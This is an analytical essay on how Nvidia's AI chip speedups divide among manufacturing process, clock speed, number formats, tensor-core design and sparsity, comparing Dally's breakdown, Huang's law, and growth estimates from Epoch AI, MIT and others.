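Dally's four factors cannot all be entirely gains in energy efficiency. From the K20X to the H100, speed rose 1,000-fold while the power limit tripled, so operations per unit of energy rose only about 340-fold. The four factors multiply to about 1,000, so at least one must include speed that Nvidia gained by letting the chip draw more power. A faster clock is a common way to do that.

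The 2024 version has a similar gap. Dally puts the efficiency gain at 1,250-fold, but his other factors multiply to 2,400 without the second die. Even 1,250 may be too high. His figures imply a fourfold rise in power, and his 2022 slides list the K20X's generation at 300 watts, which would put the B200 at 1,200 watts. But the K20X was rated at 235 watts, and compared with that, the same B200 would be about 980 times as efficient.

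If the factor is clock speed, it is a poor measure of process shrinkage. The table gives the clock speeds of six chips on Dally's chart. Those for the M40, P100, V100 and A100 come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*. The MAC counts are calculated from each chip's throughput without sparsity, in the format that Dally plotted.

| Chip | Node | Clock (GHz) | Clock, relative to K20X | MACs per cycle | MACs, relative to K20X |
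|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 28 nm | 0.73 | 1.0× | 2,688 | 1.0× |
| M40 | 28 nm | 1.11 | 1.5× | 3,072 | 1.1× |
| P100 | 16 nm | 1.48 | 2.0× | 7,168 | 2.7× |
| V100 | 12 nm | 1.53 | 2.1× | 40,960 | 15× |
| A100 | 7 nm | 1.41 | 1.9× | 221,184 | 82× |
| H100 | 4 nm | 1.83 | 2.5× | 540,672 | 201× |

Clock speed is a poor measure of process shrinkage. It rose 1.5-fold between the K20X and the M40, which Nvidia made on the same 28 nm node, so a newer process can't have caused the rise. That rise is almost half of the total 2.5-fold increase on a logarithmic scale. Clock speed then fell between the V100 and the A100, although the A100's 7 nm process was far more advanced.

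Performance per watt would be a better measure of what process shrinkage contributed, but the specifications don't isolate that contribution. The H100's ordinary cores reach 67 trillion FP32 operations per second, against the K20X's 3.95 trillion. Dividing each figure by the chip's power limit gives a 5.7-fold gain in performance per watt, at the same precision and without tensor cores. Some of that gain must come from better circuit design, and the power limits don't measure what either chip draws when running FP32 code. Crediting all of it to process shrinkage would raise that factor's share of the 1,000-fold gain from 13 to 25 percent.

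### How the other 200-fold divides

The specifications confirm that MACs per cycle rose about 200-fold but don't determine how to split the 200 into 16 and 12.5. The factor of 16 assumes that each halving of number width gives a fourfold speedup, although it usually only doubles a chip's advertised speed. If precision accounts only for those doublings, going from 32 bits to 8 contributes a factor of 4, and precision's log share falls from 40 to 20 percent. The Next Platform's fourfold figure comes from this calculation. Its 100-fold figure for architecture is the product of Dally's 12.5, the twofold gain from sparsity and the other factor of four that Dally credited to number formats.

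Both rules are defensible. Counting doublings describes what a programmer gains by switching formats on an existing chip. Counting by the square describes the area and energy that shorter multipliers save, which designers can use for more multipliers on the next chip. But Dally doesn't apply his rule consistently. In the 2026 lecture he values the step from 8 bits to 4 at almost another factor of four, which would bring the total for number formats close to 64. He gives the total as 32, so the last step counts as a doubling, the same as the difference between the B200's advertised FP8 and FP4 speeds. A 64 in the 2024 list would have made the product 9,600, almost twice the gain on the chart.

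Dally seems to have calculated the 12.5 for complex instructions by dividing 1,000 by the other three factors. Dividing by 16, 2.5 and 2 gives exactly 12.5, which would be an odd number to get by measurement. The figure is plausible, since his instruction energies imply that a matrix instruction uses about 14 times less energy per FP16 MAC than a scalar one. But if he did calculate it by division, it also includes every improvement that his list doesn't name.

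Dally's die-size factor covers only the B200's second die, so it leaves out earlier growth in chip size. TechPowerUp lists the K20X's die at 561 square millimetres, and the H100's measures 814, which gives the H100 45 percent more area for arithmetic units. A larger omission is the number of transistors, which no factor in the list represents. The H100 has about 11 times as many as the K20X, mostly because a newer process packs them more tightly.

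Dally's preferred measurement, metal pitch, also makes process shrinkage look small. Pitch is a length, and the number of transistors that fit in an area grows roughly with the square of the shrinkage in length. A pitch that shrinks by a factor of a little less than three is consistent with the 7.5-fold rise in transistor density between the M40 and the H100. Dally credits process with the factor of three and counts the extra arithmetic units that fit on the denser silicon as gains from number formats and instructions.

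## Counting transistors: the case that the manufacturing process did more

If the H100's extra transistors are credited to its newer manufacturing process, process shrinkage's share of the 1,000-fold gain over the K20X more than triples. The underlying figures are the same either way.

### The same gain, divided by transistors

If each transistor in the H100 did as much arithmetic per clock cycle as one in the K20X, the H100 would be about 28 times as fast, because it has 11.3 times as many transistors and a clock 2.5 times as fast. Its advertised speed is 1,000 times the K20X's, or about 35 times this estimate. Sparsity accounts for a factor of 2, and everything else the designers did with the transistors, including tensor cores and shorter number formats, accounts for the remaining factor of 17.7.

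The factor of 17.7 is the increase in MACs per transistor per cycle. The K20X completes one MAC per cycle for every 2.6 million transistors, while the H100, using FP8, completes one for every 148,000.

Some of the extra transistors came from a bigger die, which designers can choose on any node. The die grew 1.45-fold between the two chips, while the number of transistors per square millimetre rose 7.8-fold.

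| Factor | Gain from K20X to H100 | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 7.8× | 30% |
| Clock speed | 2.5× | 13% |
| Larger die | 1.45× | 5% |
| Design and number formats | 17.7× | 42% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% |
| Product | 1,000× | 100% |

Counting transistors gives density and clock speed together 43 percent of the speedup, compared with 13 percent for process in Dally's split. The share for design and number formats falls from 77 percent to 42. Both splits use the same clock speeds and the same factor for sparsity, so they differ only in how they divide the 200-fold rise in MACs per cycle. Dally credits all of it to formats and instructions, while counting transistors reassigns a factor of 11.3, mostly to process, and leaves a factor of 17.7 for design and formats.

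A K20X built with the H100's process and die size, with more cores and a faster clock but no other changes, would reach about 110 trillion operations per second at FP32. An H100 cut down to the K20X's transistor count and clock speed would reach about 70 trillion at FP8. The real H100 reaches almost 2,000 trillion at FP8 without sparsity, because the gains from manufacturing multiply with those from architecture and lower precision.

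Google's first AI chip was something close to the cut-down H100. It was made on a 28 nm process, according to Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*. Its 256×256 grid completes 65,536 INT8 MACs per cycle, 24 times as many as the K20X, which was made on the same class of node. The comparison somewhat overstates the contribution of design, since Google's chip lacked the graphics and FP64 hardware that takes up part of a K20X.

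The factor of 17.7 still combines the gains from tensor cores and number formats. If halving the width of a number doubles speed, the move from 32 bits to 8 accounts for a factor of 4 and leaves 4.4 for design. Dally credits the same move with a 16-fold gain, which would leave only 1.1 for design and mean that the tensor cores contributed almost nothing. That is hard to believe, because the V100 was much faster than the P100 at the same precision.

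### The Accelerator Wall

Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff, of Princeton University, worked out a general method for separating a chip's design from its silicon. They collected data sheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs and used them to model how fast a chip should be on physical grounds alone. The model takes in the chip's node, its die size or transistor count, its clock speed and its power limit. Fuchs and Wentzlaff then divide the speedup measured on a real task by the speedup the model predicts:

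chip specialization return = measured gain ÷ gain predicted from physical properties

A return of 1 means the chip improved as much as its silicon did, and a return of 2 means better design, software or algorithms doubled the speed on top of that.

Bitcoin mining chips are the most extreme case. Their speed per square millimetre rose 510-fold in under four years. In the model, better transistors account for a factor of 307 and design for the remaining 1.7, which is less than a tenth of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

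Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared GPUs using frame rates in 24 video games. Between chips made on a 65 nm process and chips made on a 16 nm one, frame rates and frames per unit of energy rose 13- to 16-fold, while the return was between 1.0 and 1.6. Even at 1.6, design accounts for less than a fifth of the gain. The first GPU design on a new node usually made worse use of its silicon than the last design on the old node, and later designs then caught up. There was no lasting improvement over the whole period, and the 16 nm Pascal generation used its silicon about as well as the 65 nm Tesla generation.

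These GPU results carry over poorly to AI. The data end in 2017 with Pascal, the P100's generation, so they include no tensor cores, and games gain little from 8-bit arithmetic. A rough version of the same ratio, using transistor count and clock speed, gives a return of about 18 for the gain from the K20X to the H100 without sparsity, more than ten times the highest figure for games.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied neural networks on FPGAs, chips whose circuits customers can rewire after buying them. Researchers' implementations of AlexNet became 24 times as fast within a few years, and those of VGG-16, a larger network, about 9 times as fast. All of them ran on 28 nm or 20 nm chips, and the return reached 6. However, the fastest designs had no better return than slower ones, and were faster because they used more of the chip.

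Fuchs and Wentzlaff wrote in a later article on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, that returns were still improving in deep learning because the field was young. They called optimization gains "non-recurring" and expected the improvement to fade as the field matures, since there are only so many ways to map one calculation onto a fixed number of transistors.

### Other estimates of what transistors contribute

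Khan and Mann (2020), in *AI Chips*, treat density as a precondition for better design. One of their headings is "Increasing Transistor Density Unlocks Improved Designs for Efficiency and Speed". According to the summary on the website of CSET, the Georgetown think tank that published the report, AI chips gain from larger numbers of smaller, faster transistors, as general-purpose processors do. They also gain from features made for AI, such as heavy parallelism and low-precision numbers. Khan and Mann estimate the combined advantage over CPUs at tens to thousands of times, but the summary doesn't separate the contributions of the two sources.

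Robi Rahman of Epoch AI also names both causes without giving the share due to each. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (2024), he attributes the growth in FP16 speed to rising transistor counts and other manufacturing improvements, and to specialised design for AI. He lists tensor cores and number formats made for machine learning as sources of additional gains. Neither work contradicts the 43 percent figure or independently supports it.

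*The pace of progress 4 years later* checks a forecaster's own earlier prediction that speed on AI workloads would rise with transistor scaling. It reports that AI chips had improved so fast that the effect of transistors was "lost in the noise". It attributes this partly to specialisation, with manufacturers putting large numbers of transistors into systolic arrays, which are grids of MAC units like the one in Google's chip.

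*Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, comes closest to rebutting the transistor account. It estimates that moving from a 12 nm to a 3 nm process, with the same design and a die of about 800 square millimetres, makes large language models run at most 2.9 times as fast. Traditional readings of Moore's law would suggest eight times.

The estimate divides a program's running time into three parts. In the language-model case, 64 percent of the time goes on arithmetic, 26 percent on moving data to and from memory, and 10 percent on work limited by delays. Arithmetic speeds up 14.5-fold, because density rises 6.7-fold and the clock 2.17-fold. Memory transfers don't speed up at all, since manufacturers can attach fast memory to chips from older nodes too. If the delay-limited work speeds up by the square root of the density gain, about 2.6-fold, the total is:

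speedup = 1 ÷ (0.26 + 0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) = 2.9

The factor of 14.5 for arithmetic comes from multiplying density by clock speed, as in the transistor-based split. *Defying Moore* therefore agrees that a newer node greatly raises peak throughput. Its total is low because memory limits the speedup, and memory would also limit a chip that gained its arithmetic speed from tensor cores or shorter numbers. The article also argues that a specialised 12 nm design could outperform the A100 and the H100, but it relies on a model of a proposed chip called Galileo, which is weaker evidence than a measurement.

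### Power and clock speed

The transistor-based split has two weaknesses, and both make process shrinkage look more important than it was.

The more serious one is power. A chip that switches 28 times as many transistors per second on three times the power must use less than a ninth of the energy per switch. That has been hard to achieve with newer processes. According to the scaling figures in *Defying Moore*, a circuit moved from 12 nm to 5 nm takes up 0.22 times the area but draws 0.43 times the power, so a die of the same size filled with such circuits would draw about twice as much power. In Fuchs and Wentzlaff's model, an 800-square-millimetre chip at 5 nm reaches about 1,000 times the throughput of a tiny 45 nm chip if power is unlimited, but only about 300 times within an 800-watt limit. Engineers call the transistors that a chip lacks the power to run "dark silicon".

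The model includes formulas for how much switching a given power limit allows, measured as billions of transistors multiplied by the clock speed in gigahertz:

28 to 32 nm chips: 0.11 × watts^0.729

5 to 10 nm chips: 2.15 × watts^0.402

The formula gives 5.9 for the K20X's 235 watts, close to the chip's actual 5.2, and 30 for a 700-watt chip on the H100's class of node. By those figures, the newer process and the tripled power together contributed about a 5-fold gain, which is 24 percent of the total speedup on a log scale instead of 43 percent.

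But the H100's figure is 146, almost five times what the formula allows. Fuchs and Wentzlaff were extrapolating, because no 5 nm chips were on sale yet, and their curve was evidently too pessimistic. Many of the H100's transistors may also be in memory cells that rarely switch. Still, the power limit is a good argument for Dally's side. Matrix instructions and short numbers cut the energy of each MAC, and without those savings the H100 could not have kept so many MAC units running within 700 watts.

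The other weakness is clock speed, which rose 1.5-fold between the K20X and the M40 without a move to a newer node. Excluding that rise lowers the process's share from 43 to 37 percent. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's method has the same flaw because it uses each chip's own clock speed as an input. If a designer finds a way to run the same transistors faster, the method counts the gain as physical.

### Generations that stayed on the same node

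Comparing chips made on the same or nearly the same node is a better test, because process shrinkage can then explain little of the gain. The table breaks down the speedup of each generation after the K20X. It counts each halving of the number width as a doubling of speed and includes sparsity where Nvidia's headline figure does. The last column shows the remaining factor, the change in MACs per transistor per cycle at a fixed precision.

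| Step | Node | Total gain | Shorter numbers and sparsity | Transistors | Clock | Left for design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X to M40 | 28 nm, unchanged | 1.7× | 1× | 1.13× | 1.52× | 1.0× |
| M40 to P100 | 28 to 16 nm | 3.1× | 2× | 1.91× | 1.33× | 0.6× |
| P100 to V100 | 16 to 12 nm | 5.9× | 1× | 1.38× | 1.03× | 4.1× |
| V100 to A100 | 12 to 7 nm | 10× | 4× | 2.57× | 0.92× | 1.05× |
| A100 to H100 | 7 to 4 nm | 3.2× | 1× | 1.48× | 1.30× | 1.7× |
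| H100 to B200 | 4 nm, unchanged | 5× | 2× | 2.6× | included in next column | 0.96× |

Although the M40 has a 1.0 in the last column, its faster clock was probably the work of Nvidia's designers, since the node hadn't changed.

The V100 is the clearest evidence for the role of design. Nvidia's speeds for the P100 and the V100 are both for FP16, the clock rose only 3 percent, and transistor density hardly changed even though the process node had a newer name. The V100 had 38 percent more transistors, mostly because its die was a third larger. That leaves a factor of 4.1, or 80 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and tensor cores are the obvious cause. The gain applies only to matrix multiplication, because other calculations still run on the ordinary cores.

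Comparing the V100 with the Q8000, which the table leaves out, isolates the effect of number formats. Nvidia made both chips on the same 12 nm node, and they are almost equally fast at FP16, though the Q8000 has 12 percent fewer transistors. Nearly all of the Q8000's advantage over the V100 in Dally's chart therefore comes from the switch to INT8.

The B200 has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100 and, by Dally's figures, is 2.5 times as fast at FP8, so it does no more arithmetic per transistor at that precision.

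The second die explains most of the extra transistors. But each B200 die also has 104 billion, 30 percent more than the H100, whose die was already close to the largest that manufacturers can print. Density must therefore have risen, even though both chips are labelled "4 nm". Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia now uses custom versions of its supplier's processes, such as TSMC's 4NP. A process can also improve without smaller transistors. In 2023 Intel moved the power wires underneath the transistors, which made the transistors 6 percent faster and raised packing density by 10 percent with components of the same size, according to The Economist's *How to build more powerful chips without frying the data centre* (2025). Chips with the same node name can therefore come from noticeably different processes.

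Joining two dies can count as process or architecture, depending on the definition. Nvidia had sold cards with two GPU dies before, including the K80 of the Kepler generation, but Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that a relatively slow switch on the circuit board connected them. The B200's dies exchange 10 terabytes per second, fast enough for software to treat them as one GPU. Better manufacturing methods for joining chips made that possible. IEEE Spectrum describes a related technique for memory, in which direct copper connections join 12 chips and a base chip in test stacks 600 micrometres thick. None of this involves smaller transistors, so the second die does not count as process shrinkage.

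The B300, a 2025 update of the B200, shows how hard it is to separate the effects of precision and design. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that it reaches 14,000 trillion operations per second at FP4 and 4,500 trillion at FP8. Halving the width of the numbers therefore makes it 3.1 times as fast, whereas earlier chips gained a factor of two. Nvidia evidently devoted extra hardware to FP4, and the usual rule that halving the width doubles the speed would attribute the additional factor of 1.6 to design.

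### Generations that changed node

The A100 best supports the transistor account. At FP16 it is 2.5 times as fast as the V100, with 2.6 times as many transistors on a die of almost the same size and a slightly slower clock. Nearly all of its gain at a fixed precision therefore came from denser silicon. Using 8-bit numbers and exploiting sparsity each contribute another factor of two, which brings the headline gain to tenfold.

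The P100's transistors and clock speed should have made it about 2.5 times as fast as the M40 at FP32, but it was only about 1.5 times as fast. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found the same kind of shortfall in games when designers first moved to a new node. For the P100, the simpler explanation is that Nvidia used transistors for FP64 cores and registers. The H100's performance per transistor, by contrast, rose 1.7-fold, partly because of its faster tensor cores.

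From the K20X to the H100, the factors left for design multiply to 4.4. The V100 contributed 4.1, and the factors for the other four generations almost cancelled out. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found the same pattern in Bitcoin mining, where each move to a new type of chip brought one large jump and later gains came mainly from better transistors. Dally's emphasis on instructions therefore fits 2017 much better than the years since, and the manufacturing process contributed a lot in 2016, 2020 and 2022.

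Nvidia's 2026 generation, Rubin, moved from a 4 nm process to a 3 nm one. According to the scaling figures in *Defying Moore*, a 3 nm process fits 1.6 times as many circuits into the same area as a 5 nm process and runs them about 1.13 times as fast, so peak arithmetic per square millimetre should rise at most about 1.8-fold. The figures include no drop in power per circuit, so a full die at the same clock speed would need about 1.6 times the power. Comparing Rubin with Blackwell, the B200's generation, at FP4 removes the effect of shorter numbers, which inflated the step from the H100 to the B200. But the comparison again includes the effect of a new manufacturing process, so a speedup below 1.8-fold per square millimetre would not be evidence of better design. A larger speedup would have to come partly from design, a higher power limit or extra hardware for FP4.

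## Growth rates measured at a fixed precision

Rahman, of Epoch AI, and Del Sozzo and colleagues, at MIT, have compared large sets of chips at the same bit width. Rahman estimates that FP16 speed has grown by 36 percent a year, and Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate 62 percent. Over eight years, those rates compound to 12-fold and 48-fold gains. Nvidia claimed a 1,000-fold gain for the eight years to 2024.

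### Epoch AI's steady trend and its one-off speedups

For its 2023 study, Epoch AI collected the specifications of 47 accelerators used in well-known machine-learning experiments since 2010. Their FP32 speed on ordinary cores doubled every 2.3 years, with a likely range of 2.1 to 2.6. A second set of 1,948 GPUs, most of which AI researchers rarely used, improved at almost the same pace from a lower starting point.

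Epoch AI then measured the effect of newer formats by dividing each chip's speed in a format by its own FP32 speed, leaving out chips without dedicated support for that format. On average, compared with ordinary cores in FP32, tensor cores were about 5 times as fast in TF32, 8 times in FP16, 13 times in INT8 and 18 times in INT4. Epoch AI equates these speedups with 3 to 9 years of ordinary FP32 progress, but at one doubling every 2.3 years, they equal between 5 and 10 years.

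These averages are rough, and Epoch AI calls its own FP16 estimate very speculative. Its dataset had tensor-core speeds for only 7 chips in TF32 and 8 in FP16, and INT8 speeds for 10. The averages also come from different groups of chips, which probably explains why moving from FP16 to INT8 seems to increase speed by only about 60 percent, even though it doubles the speed of an H100. The ratios also reflect more than bit width, since Epoch AI credits matrix instructions, data compression and the removal of surplus data buffers as well.

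The method divides progress into a steady trend and a set of one-off speedups, which can be checked against the 1,000-fold gain from the K20X to the H100. FP32 speed on ordinary cores rose 17-fold, or about 33 percent a year, close to Epoch AI's trend. The H100's tensor cores are about 30 times as fast at FP8 as its ordinary cores are at FP32, and sparsity doubles that:

17 × 30 × 2 ≈ 1,000

Most of the steady part of the growth appears to come from extra transistors. In Epoch AI's data, transistors per chip doubled every 2.9 years, while clock speeds showed no significant trend. On a logarithmic scale, transistor growth accounts for about 80 percent of the growth in FP32 speed. The remaining 20 percent is uncertain because the likely ranges for the doubling times of transistor count and FP32 speed overlap.

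### The MIT study of 102 Nvidia GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues included only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. Their 102 entries include several versions of some models and range from low-power cards such as the A2 to flagships. They took peak speeds from Nvidia's documents where possible and otherwise from online databases. They treated two dies that act as one GPU as a single device.

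The speed recorded for each chip and format is that of the fastest unit available. FP16 speeds come from ordinary cores until 2016 and from tensor cores once a chip has them, starting with the V100 in 2017. FP32 speeds switch to tensor cores in 2020. The speeds of the two kinds of core are never summed, because a program can't combine them to reach a higher peak.

They then fitted an exponential curve:

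speed in year t = α × e^(β × t)

Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, and ordinary linear regression can estimate its slope β. The annual growth rate is e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β. For FP16, β is about 0.48, so speed grows 62 percent a year and doubles every 1.43 years. The line explains 91 percent of the variation in the logarithm of speed.

A second fit used only 18 top-performing GPUs, one for each year, and gave a growth rate of 69 percent a year for FP16. The researchers also fitted separate curves including the twofold gain from sparsity. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), part of its yearly AI Index, gives a third fixed-precision estimate, which falls between the other two. The growth rate in the table's first row is calculated from the doubling time.

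| Estimate | Chips | Format | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | AI accelerators, several makers | FP32, ordinary cores | 35% | 2.3 |
| Rahman | AI accelerators, several makers | FP16 | 36% | 2.3 |
| Stanford HAI | Machine-learning hardware | FP16 | 43% | 1.9 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 Nvidia GPUs | FP16 | 62% | 1.43 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 Nvidia GPUs | FP16, with sparsity | 73% | 1.27 |
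| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 Nvidia GPUs | FP32 or TF32 | 51% | 1.67 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 Nvidia GPUs | FP32 or TF32, with sparsity | 61% | 1.46 |

Prices also rose, so performance per dollar grew more slowly than these rates. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the growth in FP16 speed per dollar at 41 percent a year, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in chip performance per dollar since 2023 at 49 percent.

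### Why the two groups disagree

Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons for the gap between their figures and Epoch AI's. The first is the choice of devices. Epoch AI's dataset now covers more than 180 accelerators. It includes any chip that trained a notable AI model or was clearly built for machine learning, so it mixes Nvidia's flagships with gaming cards, Google's chips and small inference processors. Meta's first MTIA chip, from 2023, reaches 1.6 trillion FP32 operations per second, less than half the speed of the K20X from 2012. Chips like this flatten the trend, although few of them do much of the world's AI computing. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that Nvidia's data-centre GPUs better represent the progress most companies using AI have seen.

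The second reason is that Epoch AI records ordinary cores and tensor cores as separate series, while the MIT researchers combine them. They argue that the two kinds of core compete for space on the chip, so a designer can remove some of one to fit more of the other. Their example is the B300, in which Nvidia sharply cut back the FP64 cores.

The measured growth rate depends heavily on whether it includes tensor cores. In Epoch AI's chip table, the P100 reaches 21 trillion operations per second at FP16. The H100, released about six and a half years later, reaches 130 trillion on its ordinary cores and 990 trillion on its tensor cores. That is growth of about 33 percent a year without tensor cores and about 82 percent with them.

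A comparison over a longer period supports the same conclusion. The C870's FP32 speed was 0.35 trillion operations per second in 2007. The ordinary cores of Blackwell Ultra, the B300's generation, reach 80 trillion, which is growth of 35 percent a year. Its tensor cores reach about 1,125 trillion in TF32, or 57 percent a year. Comparing only Nvidia's best chips and ignoring tensor cores therefore gives almost exactly Epoch AI's rate. Both calculations use only a first and a last chip, but they suggest that combining the two kinds of core affects the growth rate more than the choice of devices does.

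Epoch AI doesn't separate the two series cleanly, either. Its table lists the B200 at 2,200 trillion operations per second in both the FP16 series and the tensor FP16 series. That can't be the speed of its ordinary cores, which reach only 62 trillion at FP32. The table also gives the AMD MI300X identical speeds in both series. A few recent chips therefore raise the 36 percent figure, and the trend for ordinary cores alone would probably be a little lower.

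The MIT method describes the past better for programs that mostly multiply matrices, since these run on tensor cores whenever the chip has them. But its smooth curve spreads the jump from the first tensor cores over all 18 years, as though a similar improvement arrived every year. Epoch AI's separate series show when the jump happened, though the resulting trend leaves out the hardware AI programs use.

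### Huang's law at 138 percent a year

Huang's law gives a much higher rate than either study. In the version Jensen Huang presented at the Computex trade show in 2024, Nvidia's AI performance rose 1,000-fold in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this amounts to 138 percent a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years. The fastest trend they found for their full set of GPUs was 73 percent a year, for FP16 with sparsity.

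They object that the comparison uses only five GPUs or chip generations and mixes number formats. The P100's speed is for FP16, while the B200's is for FP4 with sparsity. They consider mixing formats questionable as history and certainly wrong as a basis for predictions, because numbers can't keep getting shorter.

Dividing out the differences one at a time shows how much each contributes. If performance doubles each time the number width halves, moving from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of 4.

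| Comparison of the P100 with the B200 | Gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| As Nvidia presents it | 1,053× | 138% |
| At equal bit width (divided by 4) | 263× | 101% |
| Without sparsity as well (divided by 2) | 132× | 84% |
| Per die as well (divided by 2) | 66× | 69% |

On a logarithmic scale, shorter numbers account for 20 percent of the headline gain, and sparsity and the second die for 10 percent each. The remaining 60 percent is a 66-fold gain. Each B200 die has 6.8 times as many transistors as the P100, which leaves a factor of about 9.7 for tensor cores, clock speed and other design changes.

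Nvidia's choice of products also inflates the total slightly. The figure of 19 trillion is for the P100 sold as a plug-in card, while the faster module version in Dally's chart reaches 21.2 trillion. For Blackwell, the advertised 20,000 trillion would correspond to a dense FP16 speed of 2,500 trillion. Epoch AI lists that speed for the GB200, which pairs Blackwell GPUs with an Nvidia CPU, and 2,200 trillion for the B200 on its own. With the faster P100 and the slower B200, the fixed-precision gain is about 104-fold, or 79 percent a year, instead of 132-fold.

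Comparing chips at different precisions explains only about half of the difference between Huang's law and the MIT trend. At equal bit widths, with sparsity still included, speed rose 101 percent a year from the P100 to the B200, compared with 73 percent in the MIT data. Much of the remaining difference comes from the starting date. Huang's comparison begins with the P100, the last flagship before tensor cores, and the V100 arrived a year later with nearly six times the P100's FP16 speed. From the V100 to the B200, FP16 speed without sparsity rose 20-fold in seven years, or 53 percent a year, which is below the MIT trend.

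An earlier study by Epoch AI tested a more modest version of the law, which it attributes to Huang's original wording: a 25-fold improvement every five years, or about 90 percent a year. Among 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years. The study, which mainly measured speed per dollar, concluded that Huang's law was "strongly overstated". That conclusion holds for GPUs in general, but Nvidia's flagships between 2016 and 2024 came close to the original rate even at a fixed precision. From the P100 to the B200, FP16 speed without sparsity grew 84 percent a year, partly because of the B200's second die.

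### The precision changes inside the MIT trends

The MIT researchers' FP16 trend also includes a change of precision. Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 arithmetic units before the P100, so the researchers used FP32 speeds for earlier chips. Part of the rise in 2016 therefore comes from the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

The size of the effect can be estimated from the first and last chips. Performance rose from 0.35 trillion operations per second on the C870 to 2,250 trillion on the B300, or 63 percent a year, almost the same as the fitted rate. Removing one doubling lowers this to 57 percent. The fitted rate would probably fall somewhat more, because a jump near the middle of the period changes the slope of a regression line more than it changes a rate calculated from the endpoints.

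Del Sozzo and colleagues defend their choice in a footnote. Chips without FP16 units emulated the format in software on FP32 hardware, so their FP32 speed was their maximum speed for FP16 work. The researchers add that they do not assume bit widths can keep shrinking.

Nvidia could make the first part of this defence equally well. The P100 has no FP4 units, so a programmer with FP4 numbers would have to run them in a longer format, which is why Huang's law uses the P100's FP16 speed. The two calculations differ in how much they depend on this rule. The MIT trend includes one halving of bit width in 18 years, while Huang's law includes two in eight years and adds sparsity. The researchers' point about future bit widths is therefore the stronger part of their case, although their 62 percent also includes a halving that designers can't repeat at FP16.

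Their FP32 trend has a similar problem, which the footnote doesn't address. From 2020 it uses tensor-core speeds in TF32, which the researchers treat as the same format as FP32. But TF32 has only 19 bits, so part of the 51 percent growth rate for "32-bit" arithmetic comes from shorter numbers.

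## Why holding precision fixed can hide architectural gains

Treating TF32 as a 32-bit format is one of several conventions for comparing old and new chips. The choice of convention changes the growth rate in a trend fitted to 102 GPUs by some percentage points, but it can change the calculated speedup between two chips by a factor of almost 60.

The K20X data sheet, NVIDIA (2013), lists only two arithmetic speeds, one for FP64 and one for FP32. The table compares them with the speeds on NVIDIA's final H100 data sheet, after halving the H100 speeds that assume sparsity.

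| Convention | K20X (trillion operations per second) | H100 (trillion operations per second) | Gain | Gain ÷ 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, ordinary cores | 1.31 | 34 | 26× | 0.9 |
| FP32, ordinary cores | 3.94 | 67 | 17× | 0.6 |
| FP32 against TF32 on tensor cores | 3.94 | 495 | 126× | 4.4 |
| FP32 against FP16 on tensor cores | 3.94 | 989 | 250× | 8.9 |
| FP32 against FP8 on tensor cores | 3.94 | 1,979 | 500× | 17.7 |
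| The same, with sparsity | 3.94 | 3,958 | 1,000× | 35 |

The last column divides each gain by 28, the speedup expected from the H100's extra transistors and faster clock alone. A result above 1 suggests that design or shorter numbers also helped, and a result below 1 suggests that the design got worse.

At FP32, each transistor in the H100 seems to do little more than half the work of one in the K20X from ten years earlier, because the H100 has 11.3 times as many transistors but only 6.3 times as many ordinary cores. This apparent decline is unlikely to mean that Nvidia's designs got worse. Epoch AI, whose long-run trend uses FP32, warns that its FP32 price-performance figures are biased against specialised AI chips because they leave out tensor cores and low-precision formats.

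### Where the transistors went

Dividing the FP32 gain by the growth in transistors counts all 80 billion transistors in the H100, including those in its 528 tensor cores. Those cores add nothing to the chip's ordinary FP32 rate, so the calculation leaves out their output, even though they do most of the multiplying in a neural network.

Up to the H100, Nvidia added tensor cores without cutting back on wide formats. The K20X, a supercomputing part advertised for double-precision (FP64) applications, ran FP64 at a third of its FP32 speed. The H100 runs FP64 at half its FP32 speed, so the ordinary FP64 rate rose more than the FP32 rate from the K20X to the H100. Some of the H100's shortfall in FP32 speed is therefore due to its FP64 cores, which AI hardly uses.

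Del Sozzo and colleagues find that FP64 speed peaked with the H100 in 2022. The H100's tensor cores reach 67 trillion FP64 operations per second, compared with 37 trillion for the B200 and just over one trillion for the B300. The next table shows how speeds in the other formats changed. NVIDIA publishes these speeds for eight-GPU HGX boards, so the table divides them by eight. The figures exclude sparsity, and those for Rubin are preliminary. The B300's INT8 speed comes from Lockwood's notes on the chip because NVIDIA rounds its own figure heavily.

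| Format | B200 (2024) | B300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) | Rubin ÷ B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 37 | 1.25 | 33 | 0.9× |
| FP32, ordinary cores | 75 | 75 | 130 | 1.7× |
| TF32 | 1,125 | 1,125 | 2,000 | 1.8× |
| FP16 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 4,000 | 1.8× |
| INT8 | 4,500 | 154 | 250 | 0.06× |
| FP8 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 17,500 | 3.9× |
| FP4 | 9,000 | 13,500 | 35,000 | 3.9× |

Between the B200 and the B300, FP4 speed rose by half, FP64 and INT8 speeds each fell by about 96 percent, and speeds in the other formats stayed the same. Lockwood describes the B300 as new silicon with similar power consumption, built from two dies that each fill the largest printable area. Since the dies couldn't be made any bigger, the room for extra FP4 circuits probably came from circuits for FP64 and INT8, the only formats that lost speed. This is an inference, because Nvidia doesn't publish how it divides up the chip.

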